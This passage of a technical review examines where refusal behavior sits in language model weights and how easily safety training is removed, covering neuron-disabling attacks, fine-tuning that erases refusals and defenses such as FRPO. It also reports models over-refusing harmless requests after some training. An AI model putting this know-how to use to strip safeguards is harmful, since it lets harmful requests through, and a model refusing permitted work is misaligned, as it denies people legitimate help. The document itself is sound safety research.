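When Orgad and colleagues also removed the edited models' ability to refuse, the models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text. This complicates the idea that safety can be removed, because an attacker needs a model that can give useful harmful answers, and removing refusals does not ensure that.

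The harmful-answer weights were much easier to separate in safety-trained models than in pretrained ones. The released Llama and Qwen models in the main tests had been through several kinds of post-training, but Orgad and colleagues also followed OLMo 3 7B through SFT, DPO and RL in turn. Its harmful-answer weights gradually became easier to separate, especially after preference optimization. This suggests that safety training concentrated them, though the researchers note that only a controlled experiment could rule out an effect of additional training in general.

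### Refusal before safety training

Models can refuse some requests before any safety training. In *SafeEvo*, pretrained versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B refused between 16 and 48 percent of the harmful requests tested.

The team then searched each model for a refusal circuit, a small set of MLP neurons that can produce refusals on its own. The search kept the set small and favored selections in which the chosen neurons produced refusals and the remaining neurons produced compliance. The resulting circuits contained 0.74 to 0.80 percent of the neurons.

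On a dataset not used to find the circuits, the models refused every harmful request when all MLP neurons outside the circuits were switched off, and none when the circuits themselves were switched off. On a second set of requests, switching off the circuits raised the rate of harmful compliance from 33–48 percent to 88–91 percent. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised it much less.

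The refusal rates for the isolated circuits cover only harmful requests, so they don't show whether a circuit recognizes harm or refuses everything. A search over so many possible subsets might also find one that refuses when isolated but plays a smaller role in the intact model. The tests with the circuits switched off are better evidence that the models use them.

It is also unclear how much safety training these models had already received. Orgad and colleagues suspect that pretrained Qwen models have had some, because those models refuse harmful requests and show signs of the separation found in safety-trained models.

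Each model has more than one such circuit. *SafeEvo* repeated the search independently on the same checkpoint and found circuits with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.26. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 41 percent of their neurons, whereas random sets of this size would share less than 1 percent. The shared neurons might explain why switching off one circuit can remove a model's refusals even though the model has other working circuits.

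The circuits also change during safety training. The team used SFT to train Llama 3 8B to refuse and repeated the search at successive checkpoints, starting each time from the previous circuit. The overlap between circuits at neighboring checkpoints fell from 0.98 at the start to 0.78 after 20 checkpoints.

These results weaken the inference from few changed weights to localized refusals, because later refusals may rely on weights that safety training never touched.

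### Transplanting safety into an untrained model

Zong and colleagues used two pairs of models. The main safety-trained model, RealSafe-R1-7B, was trained by SFT on about 15,000 examples built around harmful requests and jailbreaks. Its counterpart is a reasoning model without that training. The other safety-trained model was made by applying SFT to Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The paper lists its counterpart only as "Llama 3.1 8B", which could mean the base model, so this pair may also differ by Meta's post-training.

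For the largest test, the team chose 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, all of which RealSafe refused and its counterpart answered. The table shows how many of these refusals each transplant carried over.

| Part transplanted | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention matrices | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP matrices | 61 | 33 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
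| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| MLP matrices of layers 8–11 | 13 | 1 |

The MLP matrices transferred between seven and eight times as many refusals as the attention matrices, and they also transferred far more in the Llama pair. But in a model with RealSafe's architecture, the MLP matrices hold about seven times as many weights, so the result doesn't show that an average MLP weight matters more than an average attention weight.

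Zong and colleagues also report that refusal is concentrated in the middle of the network. When they added four-layer MLP blocks one at a time, choosing the most effective block at each step, layers 8 to 11 came first in all six combinations of model and test set. In two of the six, however, those layers alone produced no more refusals than some other blocks, and a tiebreak put them first.

The differences between blocks were also small. In the 100-prompt test, layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals and the next best block produced 11. Transplanting five complete layers produced 8 refusals whether they came from the start, the middle or the end of the network.

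The parts also interact. Transferring the two halves of the network separately produced 24 and 44 refusals, but together they form the full safety-trained model, which refused all 100. Transferring more blocks didn't always produce more refusals, since six of the seven MLP blocks produced 64 and all seven produced 61. In this model, refusals seem to depend on changes across much of the network.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, place the part critical to safety near the output instead. They studied models aligned with SFT or DPO and measured how much changes in the weights affect the probability of a refusal. Even before safety training, this sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions. The strongest direction in each matrix accounted for 49 percent of the measured sensitivity overall, compared with 27 percent for answering science questions, and the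 gap was largest in the last few layers.

They also swapped internal signals between a model that refused and a later version that had stopped refusing, and found the largest effect in the final layer. This test favors late layers because the final layer's output determines the next token, so swapping that output must carry over the choice between refusing and complying, whichever layer produced it.

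The two locations could both be correct. Middle layers might largely determine whether the model refuses, while the last layers turn that decision into words. A transplant and a sensitivity measurement would then identify different stages of the same process.

### Training only the chosen neurons

After finding refusal circuits in the pretrained models, *SafeEvo* tried to train safety into those circuits alone. It ran SFT and DPO with LoRA on the whole model, on only the circuit, and on a random set of neurons the same size as the circuit. For Mistral, it used an instruction-tuned version. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on the HarmBench test set.

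| Model and method | Before | Whole model | Random neurons | Refusal circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 50.3 | 17.0 | 18.9 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 50.3 | 17.0 | 6.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 34.0 | 0.6 | 20.8 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 34.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 39.6 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 2.5 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 39.6 | 16.4 | 37.7 | 7.6 |

The circuit did better than random neurons in five of the six cases and tied in the other. Its lead held up in a repeat of the comparison with four random seeds. Location therefore matters for how well a model learns to refuse, but random neurons often worked well too, as they did for mathematics.

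Training only the circuit also caused less unnecessary refusal. In a test of over-refusal, the Llama model refused 1.6 percent of harmless requests after circuit-only SFT, compared with 18.8 percent after SFT of the whole model. This may be partly because circuit-only training changed the model less. On the harmful requests in the same test, the model complied 64.5 percent of the time before training, 62 percent after circuit-only training, and 50.5 percent after full training.

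In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained even fewer parameters. They started from released instruction-tuned models that had already received various kinds of safety training, and selected MLP neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. They then grouped the neurons that respond alike and used SFT to train a single shared change for each group. During ordinary safety SFT, neurons in the same group received gradients in similar directions, which helps explain why one change can work for the whole group.

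Training only 400,000 parameters per model cut the average success rate of jailbreaks across ten text models from 44.5 to 1.1 percent. Supervised fine-tuning of all the weights cut it to 1.0 percent. The harmful requests in the training data were all plainly worded, so what the models learned carried over to disguised requests.

The main comparison doesn't include a run on random neurons, so it can't show how much the choice of neurons contributed. It does include SN-Tune, an older method that also trains only selected safety neurons. Jailbreaks succeeded 50.4 percent of the time after SN-Tune, more often than before it. *SafeEvo* reports the opposite result for SN-Tune on Llama 3 8B, where no harmful requests succeeded, but the model also refused 86 percent of harmless ones. The outcome evidently depends on how the training uses the safety neurons, not just on selecting them.

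### The case against a separate safety subspace

The strongest evidence against localized safety comes from *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025). Some defenses assume that safety training changes a model along a distinct set of directions, a "safety subspace", which developers could protect during further training. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights.

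They subtracted the base model's weights from those of the released aligned model and found the strongest directions of the difference. They did the same with versions that they had trained for safety themselves, using SFT on answers labeled safe. Then they trained the aligned models further, either on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 harmful examples. For each new update $\Delta$, they measured how much of it lay within the $k$ strongest directions of the safety update:

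$$\mathcal{E}_k(\Delta) = \frac{\lVert P_k\,\Delta\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\Delta\rVert_F^2}$$

Here $P_k$ keeps only the part of a matrix that lies in those directions, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ adds up the squares of its entries. The shares were the same for harmful training and mathematics training, and no larger than for random directions. If safety had its own subspace, harmful training should change the weights mostly inside it and mathematics training mostly outside it.

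The strongest directions had more effect on behavior than random ones. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of an update in those directions, the mathematics model retained more of its new skill and the harmful model more of its harmfulness. They conclude that a model changes easily along these directions, whatever it is learning.

Their next test was closer to a practical defense. They mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data, trained on the mixture, and removed the part of the update that lay in the strongest safety directions. This reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random directions did, but it lowered mathematics scores faster.

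Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of the updates. The update from harmful training overlapped most with the one from mathematics training, although harmful training and safety training might be expected to share the most directions because they affect refusals in opposite ways. In the models they had trained for safety themselves, the safety update also overlapped most with mathematics. No single layer separated safety from other learning, and the findings were the same when they used DPO for the safety training.

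These experiments are compatible with the studies that disabled neurons, because they test different things. Suppose a model uses thousands of weights to process requests of every kind, and ten others to refuse requests it has classified as harmful. Safety training adjusts all of them. Disabling the ten weights would stop the refusals and leave the model's other abilities intact, so refusal would look localized. But the strongest directions of the update would come from the thousands of shared weights and would look like general learning.

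The subspace tests cover only linear subspaces built from the strongest directions of an update, so they can't rule out that the part that matters for safety is small or lies elsewhere. Ponkshe and colleagues also started their own safety training from base models, which had to learn how to answer questions at the same time. This general learning could easily dominate the strongest directions.

Still, Ponkshe and colleagues start from a weight update, so their results bear more directly on sparse updates than the searches for safety neurons do. They couldn't locate safety from the update, but they examined directions rather than individual changed weights, so whether those weights matter remains an open question.

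### Training that spreads safety out

If refusals depend on a few neurons, developers may be able to make them depend on more. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko identified the neurons that refusals relied on most in four released instruction-tuned models. They then trained the models with DPO on 1,000 safety comparisons and 1,000 harmless examples, switching off the identified neurons in stages, most important first, so the models had to learn to refuse without them. At the end they switched all the neurons back on.

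The earlier refusal-score example shows why this could help. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the score, and the model refuses when the total exceeds 5. Training with those ten switched off teaches ten others to do the same job. With all twenty active, the score is 20. If an attacker disables the original ten, the score is still 10 and the model still refuses.

The table shows the results of an attack that disables safety neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko ran the attack from scratch on each trained model. Scores range from 0, where the model refuses or gives no useful help, to 1. In the last column, the attack could disable three times as many neurons.

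| Model | Before training | After training | After training, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The models also resisted two other attacks on their internals that the training hadn't used. Ordinary jailbreak prompts became less effective, and their average success rate against Llama 3 8B fell from 48 to 18 percent. The models refused harmless requests about as often as before, and most of their scores on general benchmarks changed by less than 4 points.

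Extra safety training alone doesn't explain the improvement. On Gemma, the full method lowered the attack's score to 0.23, while DPO without switching off any neurons lowered it only to 0.52, and switching off random neurons lowered it to 0.50. Switching off all the safety neurons at the start, instead of gradually, lowered it to 0.38.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko infer how widely safety is spread in the trained models from the failure of attacks that rely on it being concentrated, but they don't measure the spread directly. The new refusals could be stronger as well as more widely spread, which would fit the improvement against ordinary jailbreaks.

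*NeuronGuard* (2026) describes a similar method that keeps updating its list of safety neurons as training changes the model. This should prevent refusals from moving to another small group of neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko found that a single list, made before training, was enough against the attacks they tried.

How developers train a model therefore affects how concentrated its safety behavior is. Preference optimization seems to have concentrated the weights behind harmful answers in OLMo 3, while DPO with some neurons switched off made refusals in four other models less dependent on a few neurons. Both are forms of preference optimization, so knowing the type of training isn't enough to predict how localized the behavior will be.

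### Are the changed weights the critical ones?

The second step of the argument holds only if refusals depend on the weights that RL changes. No published study seems to have tested this. The models in this research learned safety through SFT, preference optimization or a mixture of methods, and none learned it through RL alone. The OLMo 3 sequence includes a separate RL stage, but Orgad and colleagues used the sequence to study harmful answers and didn't check which weights the RL stage changed.

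Researchers could run the test on a model saved before and after RL safety training. They would separately identify the weights that changed and the weights that refusals depend on, then check whether the two sets overlap more than they would by chance.

The comparison would have to cover individual weights, because evenly spread RL changes reach practically every neuron, including the safety neurons.

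The comparison would also need to account for the size of the weights. In bfloat16, visible changes occur mostly in small weights. Many methods for finding critical weights, including the one Orgad and colleagues used, multiply a weight by its gradient and so tend to select large ones. The changed weights and the critical weights could therefore overlap less than expected by chance even if RL had trained exactly the part of the network that produces refusals. A fair control would compare each critical weight with random weights of similar size in the same matrix.

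## Durability tests: does RL-trained safety come off more easily?

A safety-trained model can lose its refusals if someone goes back to a checkpoint from before the safety training, trains the model further, or damages the parts that produce refusals. The sparsity of the weight updates matters differently in each case.

### Three ways to lose a trained behavior

**Restoring an earlier checkpoint** is trivial for anyone who has it, however many weights the training changed. Sparsity only makes the file of differences smaller. Someone who has only the finished model can't reverse the update this way, because the finished weights don't show which ones changed or what their old values were. Restoring the checkpoint also removes everything else the model learned in that training stage.

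Reverting to the checkpoint before RL doesn't usually eliminate refusals either. Guo and colleagues describe SFT followed by RL or preference optimization as standard practice, and the SFT data often include refusals. In most released models, the RL update therefore accounts for only part of the safety behavior.

**Later training** can weaken refusals, intentionally or not, and the number of weights that RL changed is a poor guide to how much they will weaken. In the earlier refusal-score example, RL changed 100 of 1,000 weights and raised the score to 10, and the model refuses when the score is above 5. If training on something else moves all 1,000 weights by 0.1 in random directions, the score typically shifts by about $\sqrt{1000} \times 0.1 \approx 3.2$, so the model usually still refuses. If the later training instead lowers every weight by 0.01, the score falls from 10 to 0 and the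 model stops refusing.

Both results would be the same if the safety training had reached a score of 10 with a dense update that added 0.01 to every weight. In this network, durability depends on how far the score is above the threshold and whether later training lowers it, and sparsity affects neither.

**Damaging selected parts** of a model is the attack that sparsity could help most, but only if refusals depend on the weights that RL changed. The studies of safety neurons didn't check whether they do. Averaging a model's weights with another model's is a less selective kind of damage, and it harmed some RL-trained models much more than others.

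Later training is the case with the most direct evidence.

### Harmless training can undo refusals

Guo and colleagues started with the released chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made two safer versions of each with SFT on either 256 or about 10,000 refusals of harmful requests. They then trained all the weights of each model on 100 harmless instruction-following examples. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25 percent.

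| Model | Harmful compliance before (%) | Harmful compliance after (%) | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 68.6 | 55.0 |
| Llama, 256 refusals | 0 | 85.7 | 66.5 | 52.5 |
| Llama, 10,000 refusals | 0 | 59.6 | 63.1 | 47.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 74.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen, 256 refusals | 0 | 72.4 | 74.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen, 10,000 refusals | 0 | 67.5 | 73.7 | 68.7 |

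All six models lost most of their refusals. Three of the four that had received extra safety training ended up complying more often than the released model they came from, although their compliance rate had started at zero. A perfect refusal rate at the end of safety training is therefore a poor predictor of how durable the refusals are.

Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild by comparison. That fits the Qwen models, which lost 3 to 5 points on MMLU, but the Llama models lost 14 to 16. The Qwen results are therefore the better evidence that refusals are more fragile than other abilities.

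The extra safety training in these models was SFT, which normally changes nearly all of a model's weights. The updates were therefore probably dense, yet they didn't protect the refusals. This weakens the argument that RL-trained safety is easy to remove *because* its updates are sparse. Guo and colleagues say they didn't evaluate RLHF, so the results don't show how RL-trained safety would have done under the same conditions.

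One common explanation for the loss of refusals is that a few of the harmless examples happen to conflict directly with refusing. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained models on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety. In most comparisons the models lost fewer refusals, so conflict does make the loss worse. But it isn't necessary for the loss, because every model still complied with more than half of the harmful requests.

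Their explanation is that harmless training disrupts the last step, in which the model turns its recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. After the training, the probability of refusing was 11 times as sensitive as before to changes in one of the last layer's matrices. For a model trained on science questions, it was only 1.2 times as sensitive. Guo and colleagues also read off which words each layer favored. Signals for a refusal still grew stronger toward the end of the network, but signals for compliance rose earlier and ended up stronger.

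The refusals also came back quickly. Training on 10 safety examples reduced harmful compliance to zero again, and 50 were enough after a longer run on 5,000 harmless examples. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model had kept its knowledge of what is harmful. But refusing may be easy to learn. A useful control would be to count how many examples a model with no safety training needs to reach zero harmful compliance.

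*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) provides better support. They trained a simple classifier to detect harmful answers from a model's internal signals at the tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. The classifier was more than 99.5 percent accurate in validation across several model families, and it kept working after further training of the underlying model, whether harmless or adversarial. A model can therefore stop refusing while still representing the difference between harmful and harmless text.

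The form of the later update also matters. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA for the 100 harmless examples, the Llama models afterward complied with 2 to 25 percent of the harmful requests and the Qwen models with less than 5 percent. The two released models complied slightly less often than before. After 5,000 examples, the Llama models complied with 31 to 59 percent. LoRA probably helps by limiting how far the model moves, and that protection weakens as training continues. Its advantage can't come from leaving most weights alone, because LoRA changes almost every entry of the matrices it is added to.

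### Refusals trained with RL

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) tested refusals that models had learned through RL. They trained Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. Automated judges scored answers to the harmful prompts for safety, and a reward model scored answers to the harmless ones for helpfulness, so that a model couldn't score well by refusing everything.

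They then trained the models on ordinary data in three ways: SFT on Alpaca, which contains general instructions; SFT on GSM8K, the school math problems; and RL on UltraFeedback, which contains prompts used to train helpfulness. Safety declined in all three. Under math training, Mistral's refusals fell more sharply than Qwen's. Mistral had no built-in guardrails, so more of its refusal behavior must have come from the GRPO stage. This fits the idea that refusals learned only through RL are fragile, but the models also differ in pretraining and in many other ways.

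Models lost more safety the further their answers moved from those they gave just after safety training, as measured by KL divergence. Larger Qwen models lost less safety. Across many training settings, most runs had a KL divergence of 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token. Above about 0.3, helpfulness collapsed as well.

The RL on UltraFeedback eroded safety differently. It rewarded long, detailed answers to complex prompts, and the models' answers to harmful prompts also became more detailed. Ordinary RL can therefore weaken safety even though it tends to keep a model close to its starting point.

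Sabbaghi and colleagues tried to make the refusals last by changing the goal of the safety training. GRPO maximizes the average reward of the model as it is now. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), maximizes the reward that would remain after the worst change within a fixed KL distance $\rho$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{Q:\,D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\pi)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\,[r(x,y)]$$

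Here $\pi$ is the model in safety training and $Q$ is any model that later training might turn it into. Searching over every possible $Q$ would be impractical, but the worst one has a simple form. It makes each answer more common by a factor proportional to $e^{-r/\lambda}$, so the worst answers gain the most. The training goal then becomes, apart from the usual KL penalty,

$$J_\lambda(\pi) = -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\Big]$$

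A smaller $\lambda$ puts more weight on rare bad answers, and a very large one gives ordinary GRPO. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.9, while another earns 1 in 95 percent of its answers and 0 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.95, so GRPO prefers it. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the value that Sabbaghi and colleagues used for safety, the first model scores 0.9 and the second only

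$$-0.2\,\log\big(0.95\,e^{-5} + 0.05\big) \approx 0.58$$

FRPO's objective therefore favors the consistent model, because the other model already gives harmful answers 5 percent of the time, and later training only has to make them more common.

After training on Alpaca and GSM8K, the FRPO models kept more of their refusals than the GRPO models, and the gap was larger in Mistral after mathematics training. Mistral scored 56.2 percent on GSM8K with FRPO and 55.5 percent with GRPO, so the FRPO model did not keep more refusals simply by learning less. Under RL on UltraFeedback, FRPO preserved more safety, but the models became slightly less helpful.

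FRPO also worked outside safety. Sabbaghi and colleagues used RL to train a Qwen model on mathematics and then SFT to train it on programming. After SFT, the GRPO version's score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 73.0 to 42.3 percent, while the version with the best FRPO setting fell from 73.0 to 64.5. The two did equally well at programming. The model had scored 56.6 percent before any RL, so the GRPO version ended up worse at mathematics than the original. SFT seems to have completely removed the skill gained through RL, but the same programming data might also have damaged the original model.

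FRPO and GRPO are both RL methods. In the safety experiments, they used the same prompts and ended at about the same KL distance from the starting model, but the refusals they produced were not equally durable. Knowing that a model learned its refusals through RL is therefore not enough to predict how well they will last.

Adding a standard method that makes the reward less sensitive to small changes in the weights helped GRPO, but less than FRPO, which works with changes in the answers. When Sabbaghi and colleagues let FRPO move further from the starting model during safety training, within limits that preserved helpfulness, the refusals lasted better. RL's tendency to make only small changes may help a model keep its old abilities but make what it has just learned less durable.

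The experiments can't show whether RL-trained refusals are less durable than others, because they include no models trained on the same prompts with SFT or DPO. They also don't test sparse updates, because Sabbaghi and colleagues used LoRA for the safety training and didn't count how many weights changed.

### The same refusals can differ in durability

Comparing training methods fairly also requires controlling for the data. *LoX* (2025) used DPO to train Llama 2 7B for safety on different numbers of examples, then trained it on other data. Afterward, attacks succeeded 33 percent of the time on the model trained with 22,500 safety examples and 15 percent of the time on the one trained with 65,600. If an RL model and a DPO model differ in durability, the amount of safety data could be the reason. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) examines whether durability also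 depends on how closely the safety data resemble the data used later.

Differences can even go back to pretraining. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pretrained model with 1 billion weights. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. They then gave all six copies the same SFT, which taught them to refuse.

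After SFT, the copy last trained on safety text and the one last trained on web pages differed by about one point on refusals, general ability and instruction following. Lu and colleagues then trained both on data unrelated to safety. DPO on general preferences lowered refusals by 32.2 points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy. GRPO on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers lowered them by 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively. Both copies learned the arithmetic about equally well, rising from almost zero to 59 percent accuracy, so learning less doesn't explain the safety copy's smaller drop in refusals on that task.

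In another comparison, the timing of the safety text mattered. Two copies of a model trained on the same web and safety text in opposite orders. On one set of harmful requests, refusal fell 2.6 points under DPO in the copy that trained on the safety text last and 12.7 points in the copy that trained on it first. Text about how AI models should behave gave no consistent protection, even though it contained more refusal phrases than the safety text.

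The effect may be small in practice. It shrank from 9.1 points to about half a point when Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining rather than after 49 billion. The copy with more durable refusals also refused more harmless requests, so part of what lasted was a general tendency to refuse.

The experiment shows that RL on an unrelated task can remove some SFT-trained safety. It also shows that two models with nearly the same test results can differ in how much refusal they later lose, which is a problem for any comparison of released models. It doesn't measure the durability of RL-trained safety, because the refusals were taught by SFT.

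### Safer at the end of training

Two studies compare SFT and RL for safety training more directly, but both measure how safe the models are when training ends.

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of training a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. They first gave the model a short round of SFT so that it would reason before answering. Using the same prompts and similar amounts of computation, they then trained one version with SFT on a larger model's answers, one with DPO, and two with GRPO, one with written-out reasoning and one without. They trained each version on five mixtures of harmful and harmless prompts, then measured how often it resisted four kinds of jailbreak and how often it answered harmless questions that sounded dangerous.

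RL with reasoning gave the best balance of resisting attacks and answering harmless questions. RL without reasoning did better overall than SFT with reasoning. Changing the share of harmful prompts clearly affected the RL models but had little effect on the SFT and DPO models. Kim and colleagues found that SFT easily overfitted to prompts like those in its training data.

SFT with reasoning held up better than RL without reasoning against an attack that uses the model's weights to optimize the prompt, but worse against an attack in which another model rewrites the request. As in other comparisons of SFT and RL, the two methods trained on answers from different sources, so the method alone may not explain these differences.

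*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compares RL and SFT on larger reasoning models. The RL runs used the prompts from STAR-1, a carefully filtered safety dataset. One set of SFT runs used STAR-1's prompts and answers, and another used a different safety dataset, SafeChain. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 on two safety benchmarks, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems.

| Model and training | AttaQ (safety) | AIR-Bench (safety) | AIME 2024 (%) |
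|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B, before | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 42.6 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 67.6 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2 |

RL did best in every column, but the choice of SFT data mattered far more than the choice between SFT and RL. On AttaQ, the DeepSeek model's scores with the two SFT datasets differed by 0.39, while RL beat the better of them by 0.02. AIR-Bench counts refusals of harmful requests, so some of RL's larger lead there could come from RL-trained models refusing more often in general.

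These results are a reason to use RL for safety training, but they provide little evidence about whether the safety lasts, because neither study trained its finished models on anything else. A model can refuse every harmful request and still lose its safety easily, as happened when Guo and colleagues trained such models on 100 harmless examples.

### A survey of released models

*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) surveys 24 released models. It reports that an intervention on the models' internals reduced refusal by 5 to 8 points in those trained with GRPO and by about 30 points in those trained with DPO.

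The survey's GRPO and DPO groups differ in developer, size, pretraining and safety data as well as in training method, so this result does not establish that RL-trained safety is much harder to remove. All six GRPO models belong to Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and the largest has 235 billion weights. The three DPO models come from Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI and have at most 14 billion weights.

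The range of 5 to 8 points doesn't describe even the Qwen3 models well. In the survey's figures, Qwen3-8B lost 38.9 points and Qwen3-14B lost 1.4, although the survey labels both as GRPO. Two other models that the survey lists as trained with SFT and RL, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are in its most susceptible group.

The labels are also rough. Mistral's two models hardly changed, but the company hasn't disclosed how it trained them for safety. A label such as "GRPO" doesn't show how much of a model's safety came from an earlier SFT stage.

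A model that rarely refuses before the intervention can't lose many points, so its safety can look more durable than it is. The survey found that the smallest Qwen3 model was not very safe before the intervention. Hadetskyi and colleagues counted refusals by searching for set phrases, which can miss refusals worded differently. They caution that a small effect may mean a model represents harmful topics too crudely for their intervention to work, and they note that other techniques remove refusals from some models that resisted theirs.

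The survey is therefore a reason to run a controlled comparison of GRPO and DPO, but it provides little evidence about what that comparison would show.

### Is RL-trained safety shallow or sturdy?

The better argument that RL-trained safety is shallow is that GRPO hardly strengthens refusal once a model nearly always refuses, so the model may end up refusing by only a small margin. This happens because the scores on a prompt provide no training signal when they are all the same. Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request 95 percent of the time, each answer scores 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and GRPO samples eight answers at a time. All eight will be refusals in $0.95^8 \approx 66$ percent of cases, or 92 percent if the refusal rate is 99 percent. SFT keeps raising the probability of the example refusal throughout training, though with smaller and smaller gradients.

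FRPO's success fits this argument, because it puts extra weight on the rare bad answers that mostly stop appearing during GRPO training. RL can also teach a model shortcuts. When Kim and colleagues ran RL on harmful prompts alone, the reward soon stopped rising, the answers became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too. A model that refuses everything hasn't learned to recognize harm, and later training that rewards helpful answers would directly discourage its refusals.

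There is also a case that RL-trained safety is more durable. RL works on the mistakes the model actually makes, and it lowers the probability of harmful answers as well as raising that of safe ones. This could explain why Kim and colleagues' RL models resisted jailbreaks better overall. But jailbreaks change only the prompt, while later training changes the weights, so resistance to jailbreaks is only weak evidence of resistance to later training.

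The argument for shallowness is somewhat better supported, because in one experiment, training against rare failures made refusals last longer. But the argument concerns GRPO's usual objective, which developers can change, and it would apply equally to a dense update. It is also no reason to think that SFT does better in practice, since refusals trained by SFT disappeared after very little training on harmless data.

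The models that Kim and colleagues trained would be a good starting point for a direct test. Researchers could give the SFT, DPO and RL versions the same harmless training and compare how many refusals each one keeps once its answers have changed by the same amount. They could also count the weights that changed during each version's safety training to see whether sparser updates go with less durable refusals. Ideally, the models would have no safety training before SFT, DPO or RL, so that all their refusals came from the method being tested.
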